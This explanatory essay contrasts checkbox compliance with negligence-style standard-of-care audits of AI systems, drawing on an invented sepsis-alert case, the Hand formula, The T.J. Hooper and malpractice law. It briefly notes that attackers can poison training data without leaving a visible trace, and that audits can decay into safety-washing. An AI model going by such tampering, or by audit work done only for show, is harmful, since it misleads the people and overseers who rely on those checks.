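# Standards of care and checkbox compliance as ways to audit AI systems for harm

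## What is the difference between checking compliance and judging care?

Auditors of an AI system examine the system, or the organisations behind it, against a set of expectations. If the expectations are a fixed list, the auditor checks whether the firm completed each item, such as publishing its annual bias test, training its staff and keeping its logs. Checkbox compliance means showing that a firm completed the listed steps, without judging whether they were adequate to the risk. An auditor can also compare what the firm did with what a competent and careful firm would have done in its place, given what people knew at the time. This comparison comes from negligence law, which makes people pay for injuries they carelessly cause. Lawyers call the required level of caution the standard of care, and an audit based on it can be called a care audit.

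Checking compliance and judging care can give very different results, as an invented case shows. A hospital licenses a system that reads vital signs and nurses' notes and raises an alert when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The law requires the developer to file a risk assessment and the results of a yearly accuracy test, and the hospital to file a staff training record, a log of alerts and the name of a responsible manager. Both file everything on time. In March the hospital changes its note-taking software, and the new program shortens many of the phrases the model relies on. Alerts drop from about forty a week to fifteen. Two nurses write to the manager about the drop, but nobody follows up. In May a patient whose sepsis the system missed loses a leg.

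A checkbox audit in June ends in a pass because the five documents exist and carry the right dates. The alert log shows that alerts fell by more than half, but the hospital only had to keep the log, and nobody had to read it. A care auditor with the same file would start from that log and ask why nobody looked into the drop, and whether a competent hospital would have tested the system again after changing the software that feeds it. The auditor would also ask the developer whether it knew that the model depended on the wording of notes, and whether it told its customers. There may be good answers. Perhaps the hospital admitted far fewer infected patients that spring, and the manager had checked. The care auditor has to hear and weigh such answers, which takes longer than ticking off five documents and leaves more room for dispute.

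### Audits, rules and standards

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes AI auditing as the evaluation of AI systems for safety, fairness, transparency and compliance with ethical and technical benchmarks. Developers conduct internal audits of their own systems, and independent bodies conduct external ones. Both may include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. The auditor's independence does not determine what the audit measures, because an internal auditor can judge care and an external auditor can tick boxes. For example, an external auditor using the five-item list would still have passed the hospital.

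Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule is a requirement whose content is fixed before anyone acts, such as "publish an annual bias audit" or "stop at a red light". A standard is a requirement whose content a judge, jury or auditor works out when judging the conduct, such as "take reasonable care". Which costs less depends on the setting, but in a field that changes as fast as AI, a rule may soon be out of date. Manheim and colleagues point out that ChatGPT changed its underlying model and then its modes of interaction in less than a year, so audit requirements written for the first release would have been badly inadequate for the later product.

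In the AI industry, "standard" usually means a published technical document, which may contain rules, standards in the lawyer's sense, or both. Two documents come up often. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out outcomes for managing AI risk under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. NIST describes it as "intended for voluntary use", and NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) adds that its actions "do not constitute a checklist". ISO/IEC 42001, which IEC (2023) lists as a joint publication with the International Organization for Standardization, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, the policies and processes through which it governs its AI work. Organisations can seek certification against it. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its framework for comment in December 2026 under the name SI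 Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence".

Judgement can come before harm or after it. Choi (2024) observes in *AI Malpractice* that most legal efforts on AI have gone into managing risk in advance, and reports the criticism that these efforts give injured people no civil recourse. Rules can be used both in inspections before harm and, like standards, in lawsuits after it, as traffic law shows. Police can fine a driver for running a red light even when nobody was hurt. If the driver hits a pedestrian, a court may treat the traffic violation as a breach of the standard of care in itself, under a doctrine called negligence per se. In an ordinary negligence suit, the court applies a standard instead of a rule.

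A care audit needs to apply a standard before anyone is hurt, and bank supervision comes close to this. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) published a framework for bank examiners who evaluate how banks use what it calls "Super Intelligence" in credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The framework covers testing, performance monitoring, outside vendors and the bank's own internal audit. Examiners do this work as part of normal supervision, so they don't have to wait until a customer is harmed.

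### The four elements of negligence

A person who sues for negligence ordinarily has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists these elements for the United States, and the law firm A&O Shearman gives much the same list for England in its account of *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. According to the firm, the Taskforce found no conceptual reason why negligence could not apply to harm from AI, though outcomes would depend heavily on the facts.

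Duty means that the defendant owed the injured person some degree of care. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that modern courts define duty broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and that most defendants do not contest it. According to an essay in Lawfare, developers of the most advanced AI likewise owe a duty to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. In the sepsis case, the hospital plainly owes its patient a duty, and the developer very probably does too, although it has never dealt with the patient.

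Breach means that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care. The default standard is reasonable care, which is what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same circumstances. Courts have developed several ways to decide what that was. The unread log and the ignored emails are relevant to breach.

Causation has two parts. First, the injury must not have happened but for the breach, so if the patient would have lost the leg even after a prompt alert, the hospital's carelessness did not cause the loss. Second, the link must be close enough, which usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen harm of that general kind. Choi thinks a developer has a fairly strong defence here when somebody else has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently. Choi finds the defence that the model was itself an independent actor much weaker. A developer that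 releases a volatile system without proper controls likely stays responsible, even if it could not have predicted exactly how the system would go wrong.

Damage means a kind of injury that the law compensates. Bodily harm and property damage qualify, but lost profits alone often do not. Choi notes that courts have dismissed many privacy claims as too diffuse or speculative.

Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay whether or not it was careless. The Congressional Research Service gives the sale of defective products as the prominent example. Pure strict liability makes the question of breach irrelevant, though Choi argues that notions of reasonableness have returned to most of product law.

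An auditor can assess breach and leave duty, causation and damage to the courts. If a doctor on the night shift had spotted the infection and the patient had gone home well, there would be no claim. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket, but no court will find negligence without an injury. Yet the hospital's conduct would have been the same whether or not the patient was harmed, with the same log and the same two emails. In April, when the hospital still had time to retest the system, an auditor could have made the same judgment about that conduct that a court could make after the amputation.

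Auditors who borrow the standard of care from negligence law can also apply it to harms that seldom get to court. A lending model that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants causes mostly economic loss. Many of those applicants would struggle to bring a negligence claim, but an auditor can still examine whether the lender took care.

After an injury, the patient's lawyer knows which decisions to examine, and which weeks and emails matter. An auditor who arrives before anything has gone wrong has to choose among hundreds of decisions, and may choose badly. The auditor's finding is also only an informed opinion about conduct. It doesn't bind anyone by itself, and nobody pays damages because of it.

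### Conduct and performance, developers and operators

Breach concerns what people did, whereas an accuracy score measures how a system performs. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi complains that most writing on AI liability concentrates on the system. Some commentators treat a capable AI as if it were a person and would excuse it if it behaved at least as well as a reasonable human. Others treat it as a manufactured product and look for a defect. Both approaches pay little attention to the people who chose the training data, ran the tests and decided to release the system. Choi builds on an argument by the legal scholars David Lehr and Paul Ohm that an opaque model need not come from an opaque process. An auditor may never learn why the sepsis model missed one patient, but can find out who knew about the software change and what they did next.

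Manheim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. They urge auditors to examine the process as well as the product, partly because an attacker can tamper with training data in ways that leave no perceptible trace in the finished model. They compare this to pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where inspectors cannot judge safety from the end result alone.

Performance still counts as evidence. Even careful teams sometimes build systems that fail, and luck can hide carelessness, so a drop in alerts calls for an explanation but does not prove that the team was careless. However, an auditor who looked only at conduct could pass a conscientious, well-organised team whose system was hurting people. Auditors judging care therefore also need test results, which they use to assess what the people responsible should have noticed.

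The developer and the operator of an AI system are usually different firms. The developer designs, trains or supplies the system, and the operator, which many laws call the "deployer", puts it to use. One firm can be both, and an operator that retrains a model it has bought takes on part of the developer's work. According to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 must determine its role, for example as provider, producer, user or partner. In negligence law, each firm is liable for its own carelessness and, as the Congressional Research Service explains, for that of employees acting within the scope of their jobs. Developers can be careless in design, testing, release and maintenance, and operators in how they use the system. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, quoted by Pinsent Masons, considers it "highly likely" that the developer,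 the operator or both would be liable where an AI system acts autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen acts of that kind.

NIST warns in the *AI RMF Core* that those in charge of one part of an AI system's life often cannot fully see or control the other parts. In the sepsis case, the developer knew that the model was sensitive to wording, and the hospital knew that the wording had changed. Only someone who knew both facts could see the danger. A thorough checkbox audit at each firm could miss it, because none of the five required documents covered what the firms told each other. A care auditor at either firm would have reason to ask what a competent supplier warns its customers about and what a competent customer reports back.

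### A difference of degree

The invented law required only documents, but real lists vary more. NIST's section on evaluating AI systems has thirteen items, and ten of them require the organisation to document something. Privacy risk, for instance, should be "examined and documented". A firm could meet many of these items with reports that nobody acts on. But one item in the same section can't be met with paperwork alone, because it requires a demonstration that the system is safe, that its remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, and that it can fail safely when pushed beyond the limits of its knowledge. If the hospital had been bound by such a requirement and taken it seriously, somebody would have retested the system in March.

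A firm with a high risk tolerance can honestly pass even this item, because NIST's framework lets each organisation determine its own tolerance. An auditor applying reasonable care would also judge whether that tolerance was reasonable for a system on which patients' lives depend.

Much of NIST's list also consists of standards in the legal sense. One item calls for "appropriate" methods and metrics, which leaves someone to decide later what was appropriate. Choi criticises the framework for this, citing NIST's own statements that the choice of metrics and thresholds depends on "human judgment" and that experts lack consensus on robust ways to measure. An auditor can tick the item for "appropriate metrics" with or without making a judgement about care.

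Judgements of care can decay into compliance checks. Manheim and colleagues warn that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", meaning safety work done for show that doesn't reduce the risk. At the hospital, for example, managers could respond to the amputation by introducing a monthly review in which a senior nurse considers whether the alerts still look right and writes down the reasons. For the first few months, the nurse might compare the log with what was happening on the wards. Later, the nurse might fill in a template with reasons copied from the month before, and the auditor who comes to judge the hospital's care might only count the twelve signed reviews.

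## How do courts decide whether someone took enough care?

To judge the sepsis hospital's monthly reviews, a jury would decide whether reasonably careful managers would have looked into the drop in alerts, not just whether the reviews were signed. This test goes back at least to Vaughan v. Menlove, an 1837 English case about a haystack that caught fire by itself and burned nearby buildings. Neighbours had repeatedly warned the owner, but he believed the stack was safe (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026, *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*). The court held him liable because it judged him by ordinary prudence rather than by his own opinion of the danger.

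Choi expects courts to hold everyone who builds AI models to the same standard. An unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert would both have to know what a reasonably prudent modeller knows, and neither could plead ignorance of a common technique. Courts do adjust the standard for the job, so they might expect a modeller to have the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, but compare someone who cleans training data only with a high school or college graduate.

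To decide what the careful person would have done, judges have mainly weighed the burden of a precaution against the risk, and looked at what others in the trade do and what statutes and technical standards require.

### Weighing a precaution against the risk

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In January 1944 the barge Anna C was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her lines carelessly, and the six barges soon drifted off. The Anna C struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, her attendant, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier.

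Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame because the bargee was away. He went through more than a dozen earlier decisions about unattended vessels and found no general rule in them. The owner's duty, he explained, depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Omitting a precaution is negligent when

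B < P × L

This is now known as the Hand formula. Hand put no figures into it. He noted that the January days were short and that wartime traffic kept crews constantly moving barges in and out, so an accident was easy to foresee. He also wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", since a man has to go ashore at times. The Second Circuit held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. This bargee had made up his excuse, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

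The case also shows why P × L is too crude a measure of a precaution's benefit. The court found that the men from the tug would have ignored any protest from the bargee, so his presence would not have made the barges less likely to drift off. He could only have saved the Anna C from sinking afterwards. The burden of a precaution should be compared with the part of the expected loss that the precaution removes.

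Suppose an AI system has a 6% chance of causing a $50 million harm, an expected loss of $3 million. A $2 million safeguard would cut the chance to 1% and the expected loss to $500,000. This $2.5 million reduction exceeds the safeguard's cost, so a careful developer would adopt it. But if the safeguard also blocks some legitimate requests, and lawful users lose $1 million worth of service, the burden rises to $3 million. That is more than the reduction in expected loss, so under the formula the developer may leave the safeguard out without being negligent.

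Whether someone took enough care also depends on what other precautions were available. For example, a simpler filter might cost $500,000 and cut the chance of harm from 6% to 2%. The table compares the choices.

| Choice | Burden | Chance of harm | Expected loss saved | Negligent to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | $2 million | 6% to 1% | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Safeguard, counting lost service | $3 million | 6% to 1% | $2.5 million | No |
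| Simple filter | $0.5 million | 6% to 2% | $2 million | Yes |
| Replacing the filter plan with the safeguard, ignoring lost service | $1.5 million extra | 2% to 1% | $0.5 million extra | No |

A developer that chooses the filter doesn't have to pay for the safeguard, even though the safeguard would be worth buying if nothing else were available.

### Who estimates the numbers, and what they miss

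In a lawsuit, each side's experts give evidence about the risks and the possible precautions, and a jury usually decides. Hurwitz and Lu expect experts to matter a great deal in AI cases, because jurors cannot directly judge choices such as a model's architecture or the design of its guardrails. Before any lawsuit, the developer is usually best placed to estimate the risks and the burden of precautions, since it has the test results, usage data and engineering costs. But because it also pays for the safeguards, it has a reason to overstate their burden (B) and understate the probability of harm (P).

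Small errors in the estimates can change the answer. The $2 million safeguard is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of harm by more than four percentage points. If the original chance was 4% and not 6%, the safeguard saves only $1.5 million. It would be hard to tell from experience which figure is right, because fifty similar systems would produce an average of three such harms at 6% and two at 4%, a difference that luck alone could easily explain. Laboratory tests might help, but Choi points out that the field has no agreed way to measure many of these risks.

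Many decisions don't need precise numbers, though. Someone at the sepsis hospital could have read the alert log in a few minutes a week, and a missed infection can kill, so reading it would be worthwhile on almost any plausible estimate of P. The Anna C was also a fairly easy case, because the hire of the barge already included a bargee's services during the day.

The formula is harder to apply to losses that have no market price, such as a leg or a person's privacy. Somebody has to assign them a dollar value or weigh them without one, as Hand did with the bargee's freedom to go ashore. The formula also adds up costs and benefits without regard to who gets them. If a developer saves $2 million by leaving out a safeguard, the result is the same whether strangers bear the whole risk or the developer risks only its own property.

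The result also depends on whose costs and benefits are counted. Suppose a hundred hospitals use the same model, and the $2 million safeguard would save $2.5 million across all of them. Each hospital would save only $25,000, so none would be careless for refusing to pay for the safeguard alone. The developer can install it once for all of them, so for the developer it is worth the money. An auditor who looked at the hospitals one at a time would conclude that nobody needed to act.

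### When a whole industry is careless

A firm accused of carelessness often replies that everybody else in the business does the same. The usual answer comes from a case about two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, which left Virginia in March 1928, each towing three barges of coal. They ran into a gale off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank. Four other tugs on the same route had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater the day before. The three of their masters who testified had all received weather reports by radio. The government broadcast forecasts from Arlington twice a day. The Hooper and the Montrose also had radios, but these belonged to their masters, the Montrose's was home-made, and neither worked properly.

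In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), ruled that the tugs' owner had a duty to supply working radio receivers, although no statute required them on tugs of this type. Coxe reasoned that the standard of seaworthiness does not depend on statutes and changes as knowledge and equipment improve. One captain had testified that 90% of coastal tugs carried radios, and the judge found that their use was almost universal.

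On appeal, Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, agreed that the tugs were at fault but saw no such custom. Only one company equipped its tugs with radios, and the others relied at most on their crews to bring them. Coxe had counted tugs with a radio aboard, while Hand counted owners who supplied one. The same problem could arise in AI if engineers at most firms ran a certain safety test on their own initiative but hardly any firm required it.

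Hand held that the lack of a custom did not excuse the owner. A trade's usual practice is normally prudent, he wrote, but an entire trade may have "unduly lagged" in taking up new equipment. Courts make the final decision, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A receiver cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. Tugs pulling heavy barges on a line half a mile long could not manoeuvre easily in bad weather, and without a receiver their crews could not learn of some dangers. Hand weighed burden against risk in much the same way when he expressed the test as algebra fifteen years later.

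The decision lets the standard of care rise without new legislation. Once some firms have adopted a cheap device that works, a court can find that the rest were too slow, even if they are the majority. Choi applies this to AI developers, who could not defend themselves by showing that they followed industry standards if the whole industry took too few precautions. But radio was already in established use by 1928, and Choi does not think a reasonable modeller has to use cutting-edge research, especially where it is not well established in practice.

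Courts still give custom a lot of weight. Hand's remark about universal disregard went further than the case needed, since some tugs did have radios. In the Anna C case, he left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, and suggested that any relevant custom should settle it. In medicine, customary care has traditionally been the standard itself. Hurwitz and Lu think AI companies' customs deserve less weight than most, because custom is persuasive when it reflects long experience, and the industry is too young to have much.

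### Breaking a statute and obeying one

Legislators sometimes require a specific precaution, such as using headlights at night. If a driver without headlights hits somebody, then under the doctrine of negligence per se, the injured person does not have to prove separately that a careful driver would have used them. According to Hurwitz and Lu, the statute must be meant to protect people like the injured person and to prevent the kind of harm that happened. The doctrine works best with specific requirements. A general duty to keep a workplace safe leaves the court to decide what was safe, so a violation may count only as evidence of negligence.

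The violation must also be logically connected to the alleged negligence. In Brown v. Shyne (1926), a New York case, a patient sued a practitioner who had no medical licence. The trial judge told the jury that it could infer negligence from this, but the appeal court disagreed because it found no such connection. If the sepsis hospital had filed its training record a week late, it would have broken the law, but the delay would not explain why a patient lost a leg. Courts can also excuse a violation when obeying the statute would have been more dangerous, as New York's highest court did in Tedla v. Ellman (1939).

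Obeying a statute usually gives much weaker protection, because a statute sets only a minimum for reasonable care. A driver who turns on the headlights as the law requires can still be negligent for driving too fast in fog. The radio statute in the tug case applied only to steamers carrying fifty or more people and dealt with transmitters for calling for help. Hand held that it had no bearing on whether a tug needed a receiver for weather reports. Similarly, the hospital's five documents would show that it had met the filing requirements, but the jury would still have to decide whether the hospital should have retested the system.

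One exception is pre-emption, where federal law can displace state negligence claims entirely. The US Supreme Court has held that federal law displaces some claims about medical devices that passed the federal government's full approval process. Legislatures can also write safe harbours into statutes. Hurwitz and Lu suspect that many AI firms ask for official standards partly to shield themselves from lawsuits, and warn that standards seldom give that protection unless lawmakers expressly say so.

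### Technical standards in 107 cases

Technical standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 are mostly voluntary, so courts have even less reason to treat them as decisive. To find out how courts treat them, Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a database of legal decisions, for opinions that mention "industry standard" in the same sentence as liability, and for similar combinations and the names of standards bodies. They reviewed the results by hand and kept 107 cases with a substantial discussion of standards. The cases concern products and hazards such as ladders, bicycle helmets and power lines, and only a few involve software.

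They conclude that compliance is "almost never conclusive" and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself. In a 2022 Georgia case, a federal judge let the jury hear about ISO standards as one factor among several, but would not tell the jurors that a violation was automatically a breach. In a Michigan case from the same year, the source of the requirement mattered. The court treated an industry code and the power company's internal standards only as evidence of care, but the company's failure to comply with a government permit supported a finding of negligence per se. In strict liability cases about product design, Pennsylvania courts keep evidence of compliance from the jury altogether. They reason that it is relevant to the manufacturer's conduct, not to whether the product was defective.

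Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge most of the survey's limits. The survey covers only reported decisions, mixes several states and legal doctrines, and is too small for econometric analysis. They do not count the cases in which compliance decided the outcome, so "almost never" is their reading of the sample and not a measured rate. The search also missed disputes that did not lead to a written opinion, including any in which a firm's compliance persuaded an injured person not to sue, or to settle cheaply. Compliance may therefore protect firms more often than the sample suggests.

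The team also gave its case summaries, memos and detailed outlines to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and wrote a first draft of the survey and of the discussion of AI. A human author then revised the draft. The prompts included checks, such as asking whether the model was making anything up, but some errors got through. One footnote cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which combines the names of two separate cases that the article discusses elsewhere. The main conclusion doesn't depend on that footnote and fits well with older decisions such as *The T.J. Hooper*, but a lawyer or auditor who wants to rely on a particular case should read the case itself.

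If courts treat AI the same way, a developer could show the jury its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of care. The injured person's lawyer would then ask whether the certified process had dealt with the danger that caused the injury. Hurwitz and Lu give the example of a companion app for young people whose maker had a governance process that did not cover foreseeable conversations about self-harm.

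Courts also check who a standard was written for. Several judges in the sample refused to apply workplace safety rules to manufacturers because the rules were written for employers. AI developers and operators may face the same objection if they rely on each other's standards.

### What people knew at the time

Courts judge conduct by what a careful person would have known at the time. Judge Coxe did not blame the masters of the two tugs for failing to predict the gale from the sky and the barometer. The readings were normal on the evening they passed the breakwater, and the only worrying sign was a ring around the moon. He also did not blame them for carrying on once the storm broke, because turning back would have put the barges in more danger.

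The tugs lost the case because, with working radios, their masters would have heard the weather forecasts. The master of the Montrose admitted that he would then certainly have taken shelter. The evening forecast predicted only fresh to strong winds, not the gale that reached fifty-six miles an hour, but Hand thought it enough to make a prudent master stop. Ignorance is therefore a poor defence for someone who could easily have found out. The managers of the sepsis hospital could not excuse themselves by saying they never saw the drop in alerts, because they could have read the log.

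Jurors know the outcome, and hindsight bias can make a danger look more obvious than it was. This problem is especially serious when one side offers a technical standard published after the events. In *Fillingane v. Siemens Energy & Automation, Inc* (Irving, 2002), a jury had decided in favour of the manufacturers. Hurwitz and Lu report that the Mississippi Court of Appeals held that a 1975 standard from the IEEE, an engineers' association, could not prove on its own what was widely known in 1974. The engineers who drafted it may well have known of the danger earlier, but the injured side needed other evidence that the knowledge had spread through the industry.

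A standard published after a product was built can be more useful for showing that a safer design was possible than for showing what the industry knew at the time. In *Sappington v. Skyjack, Inc* (Bye, 2008), a federal appeals court considered the death of a carpenter whose scissor lift, a mobile work platform, tipped over after its rear wheels dropped into a hole. Skyjack had built the lift in 1995. A 1999 standard required lifts to stay upright in tests of this kind of drop, and according to the family's engineering expert, all manufacturers met it by fitting "pothole protection", bars that drop down to steady the machine. Hurwitz and Lu read the decision as allowing the expert to use the 1999 standard to show that the safer design was feasible, but not to show what the industry knew in 1995.

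The family also had earlier evidence. The expert reported that one competitor had used pothole protection as early as 1987, and internal Skyjack memoranda from January 1995 discussed the need for it. The appeals court reversed the ruling that had ended the case before trial, without deciding that the lift was defective. This was a strict liability claim, so the family did not have to prove that Skyjack had been careless. In a negligence case, the memoranda would probably matter more than the standard. A later standard can help show that the burden B in the Hand formula was affordable, but only evidence from the time can show that the manufacturer should have recognised the risk.

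Hurwitz and Lu expect such disputes to become routine with AI, because developers keep changing their systems after release. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, somebody gets hurt in February, and the developer blocks the dangerous use in March. The injured person will point to the March update as proof that a fix was possible earlier. The developer will answer that it should not be punished for improving its product, and that it learned of the problem only after the injury. Test results and messages dated before the injury would show whether it already knew.

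## Should AI developers be judged as doctors are?

When a firm's tests point to a danger, the jury in an ordinary negligence case decides whether a careful firm would have acted on the results, whatever the rest of the industry does. Doctors have traditionally had more protection. The jury in a malpractice case decides whether the doctor provided customary care, meaning what competent doctors ordinarily do, and it cannot find that customary care is inadequate. The owner of the T.J. Hooper would probably have won under that test, because hardly any tug owners supplied radios.

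Like doctors, AI developers make technical decisions that jurors would struggle to judge. If courts treated developers the same way, the industry's usual practice could become the standard of care, and an auditor would first have to find out what that practice was.

### How a malpractice case works

Suppose the night-shift doctor at the sepsis hospital examined the patient, thought an infection unlikely and waited four hours before giving antibiotics. In many US states, the patient's claim cannot go ahead without a certificate of merit, in which another doctor vouches for it. At trial, doctors testify for each side about what competent doctors do for such a patient. The patient needs this testimony unless anyone could recognise the mistake, as when a surgeon leaves a clamp inside the body. The jury then decides which experts to believe and whether the doctor departed from custom.

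A doctor can win a malpractice case by showing that she followed a respected minority of doctors, such as those who would have waited for a blood test when most would have given antibiotics at once. Similarly, in *Fergen v. Sestero* (2015), Washington State's supreme court allowed judges to tell jurors that a doctor who uses reasonable care and skill is not liable merely for choosing an alternative that turned out badly.

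Patients also cannot sign away their right to sue for malpractice, as Choi points out. The same rule would be a big change for software companies, which routinely disclaim liability in their licences.

In *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, Tobey describes malpractice as imposing "heightened duties" on people with special knowledge. Choi considers this a common mistake, because ordinary reasonable care already takes skill into account. Malpractice law instead lets the profession set the standard, which may be higher or lower than what a jury would have demanded.

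Courts have given two main reasons for letting doctors set their own standard of care, according to *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024). They have said that jurors know too little to judge medical decisions and that doctors put their patients' interests ahead of their own income. In a 1985 case against Volkswagen, the Arizona Supreme Court used the second reason to explain why doctors may set their own standard and car engineers may not. The same reasoning would prevent most AI developers from setting their own standard, because they work for companies that profit from what they build.

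Choi thinks deference to doctors began when medicine had little prestige, because jurors too easily blamed doctors for deaths that no doctor could have prevented. On this account, deference was never a reward for trust. According to Peters, however, doctors were under the same rule as everyone else at the start of the twentieth century and gained their privilege as their status rose. The disagreement matters for AI developers because they could more easily show that jurors might judge them unfairly than that the public trusts them.

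Customary care is also hard to establish in practice, because expert witnesses often don't know what proportion of their colleagues would have done the same. Peters cites a suggestion that only a national survey could settle the question. An expert on AI development would have even more trouble, since companies keep much of their engineering secret.

### Judges who overruled the profession

Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma, a disease in which pressure inside the eye usually damages the optic nerve. Her ophthalmologists had not tested her eye pressure in time. Their profession did not require a routine test for patients under forty, because only about one in 25,000 of them has the disease. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held the doctors negligent anyway. It decided this itself instead of leaving it to a jury, and ordered a new trial only on the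 amount of damages.

A concurring opinion in *Helling v. Carey* stressed that the test was simple and harmless, and that early treatment could stop a disease whose effects were otherwise irreversible. But doctors would have to test about 25,000 younger patients to find one with glaucoma. At a hypothetical $10 a test, they would spend $250,000 for each case they found, plus the cost of follow-up tests for healthy patients with high readings. Saving somebody's sight may well be worth that much, but that isn't obvious, and ophthalmologists are probably better placed than judges to decide.

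The state legislature then passed a statute on the standard of care for health professionals. *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) concerned a 54-year-old woman whose severe short-sightedness doubled her risk of glaucoma. The court held that the *Helling* rule still applied despite the statute. Few courts in other states have gone as far.

English courts were at first more deferential to doctors. In Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), a patient broke both hips during electroconvulsive therapy that his doctors gave without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about using relaxants. The judge told the jury that a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of doctors is not negligent just because others disagree, and the jury found for the hospital.

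Forty years later, in the House of Lords' *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), Lord Browne-Wilkinson added a check by holding that a court may reject a body of expert opinion that has no logical basis, for instance because the experts have not properly weighed the risks against the benefits. He expected this to be rare. The case concerned a two-year-old boy who had suffered catastrophic brain damage after his breathing failed and his heart stopped. A doctor had failed to come to his bedside, but she said she would not have put a tube into his airway anyway, and the experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have done so. The boy's family lost because the court found the opinion in the doctor's favour defensible.

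In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), a Scottish case, the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, even if other doctors usually don't disclose it. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, partly because she thought that women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

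A court could similarly distinguish between building an AI system and informing people about it. The sepsis developer may need an expert's discretion to choose its training settings, but not to decide whether to tell hospitals that the model depends on the wording of notes. The comparison is imperfect because a hospital that buys software can ask better questions than most patients can.

### What the American restatement changed

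The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes "restatements", which summarise the law that courts have made and sometimes advance it slightly. Courts often follow them but do not have to. In May 2024, the institute's members approved their first restatement devoted to medical malpractice, now on sale as a volume of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*.

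The test in section 5 is whether other doctors of the same kind, in a similar situation, would regard the care as competent. The traditional test is based on what doctors do, which can differ greatly from what they consider competent. Peters reports that fifteen years after a major study showed the benefits of strict blood sugar control, only a quarter of diabetic patients were getting the recommended number of tests each year. A doctor who skipped tests could defend that choice under the traditional test by showing that most doctors did the same, but a patient could win under section 5 by showing that doctors considered the tests part of competent care.

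The change is smaller than it looks, because many courts had already moved away from custom. Peters, who advised the drafters and supports the new definition, found that by 2000 twelve US jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom, and nine others asked what a reasonable physician would do. Larry Stewart later found in a memorandum that most states' standard jury instructions used similar language, but he was a lawyer for injured patients and wanted the institute to give juries more power.

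The drafters argued over how much weight custom should keep. An early version treated custom as setting the standard, at least presumptively. The drafters removed this after critics on the patients' side objected, but the drafters' comments still describe prevailing practice as usually competent.

Mark Hall, one of the restatement's drafters, insists in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (2026) that the profession still sets the standard, and that a jury may not overrule professionals who agree on how to do something. This is compatible with rejecting custom, because a jury may still find that doctors commonly do less than they themselves regard as competent, as long as it does not replace their view of competence with its own. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing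 practice for now. The US Supreme Court cited the restatement in March 2026, but in a dispute about free speech (Hunter, 2026, *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d*).

Section 6 gives published practice guidelines more weight when they help the doctor than when they help the patient. Hall gives the example of a woman at low risk of breast cancer whose doctor tells her that she doesn't need a mammogram every year. Twenty months after her last one, she learns that she has advanced cancer. An independent federal task force recommends screening every two years, so the doctor can ask the jury for a verdict based on that guideline alone. The American Cancer Society recommends yearly screening, but the patient needs an expert as well as that guideline to win.

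Stewart and another lawyer, Robert Peck, call this unfair. Hall replies that a doctor only has to have met one acceptable standard, so a patient has to show that the doctor met none. Guidelines also often describe ideal care rather than the minimum.

If courts treated AI developers as professionals and applied the same rule, compliance with a technical standard could protect a developer more than it protected most defendants in Hurwitz and Lu's 107 cases. But the standard would have to be authoritative and cover the decision in dispute. For example, a jury could not determine from NIST's call for "appropriate" metrics whether the sepsis developer had chosen the right ones.

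### Three conditions for deferring to experts

Courts have so far refused to treat software developers as professionals. Kaner (1996) counted between one and five successful computer malpractice suits in the United States, depending on which cases qualify. Two decades later, Tobey found that American courts were still rejecting the idea almost universally.

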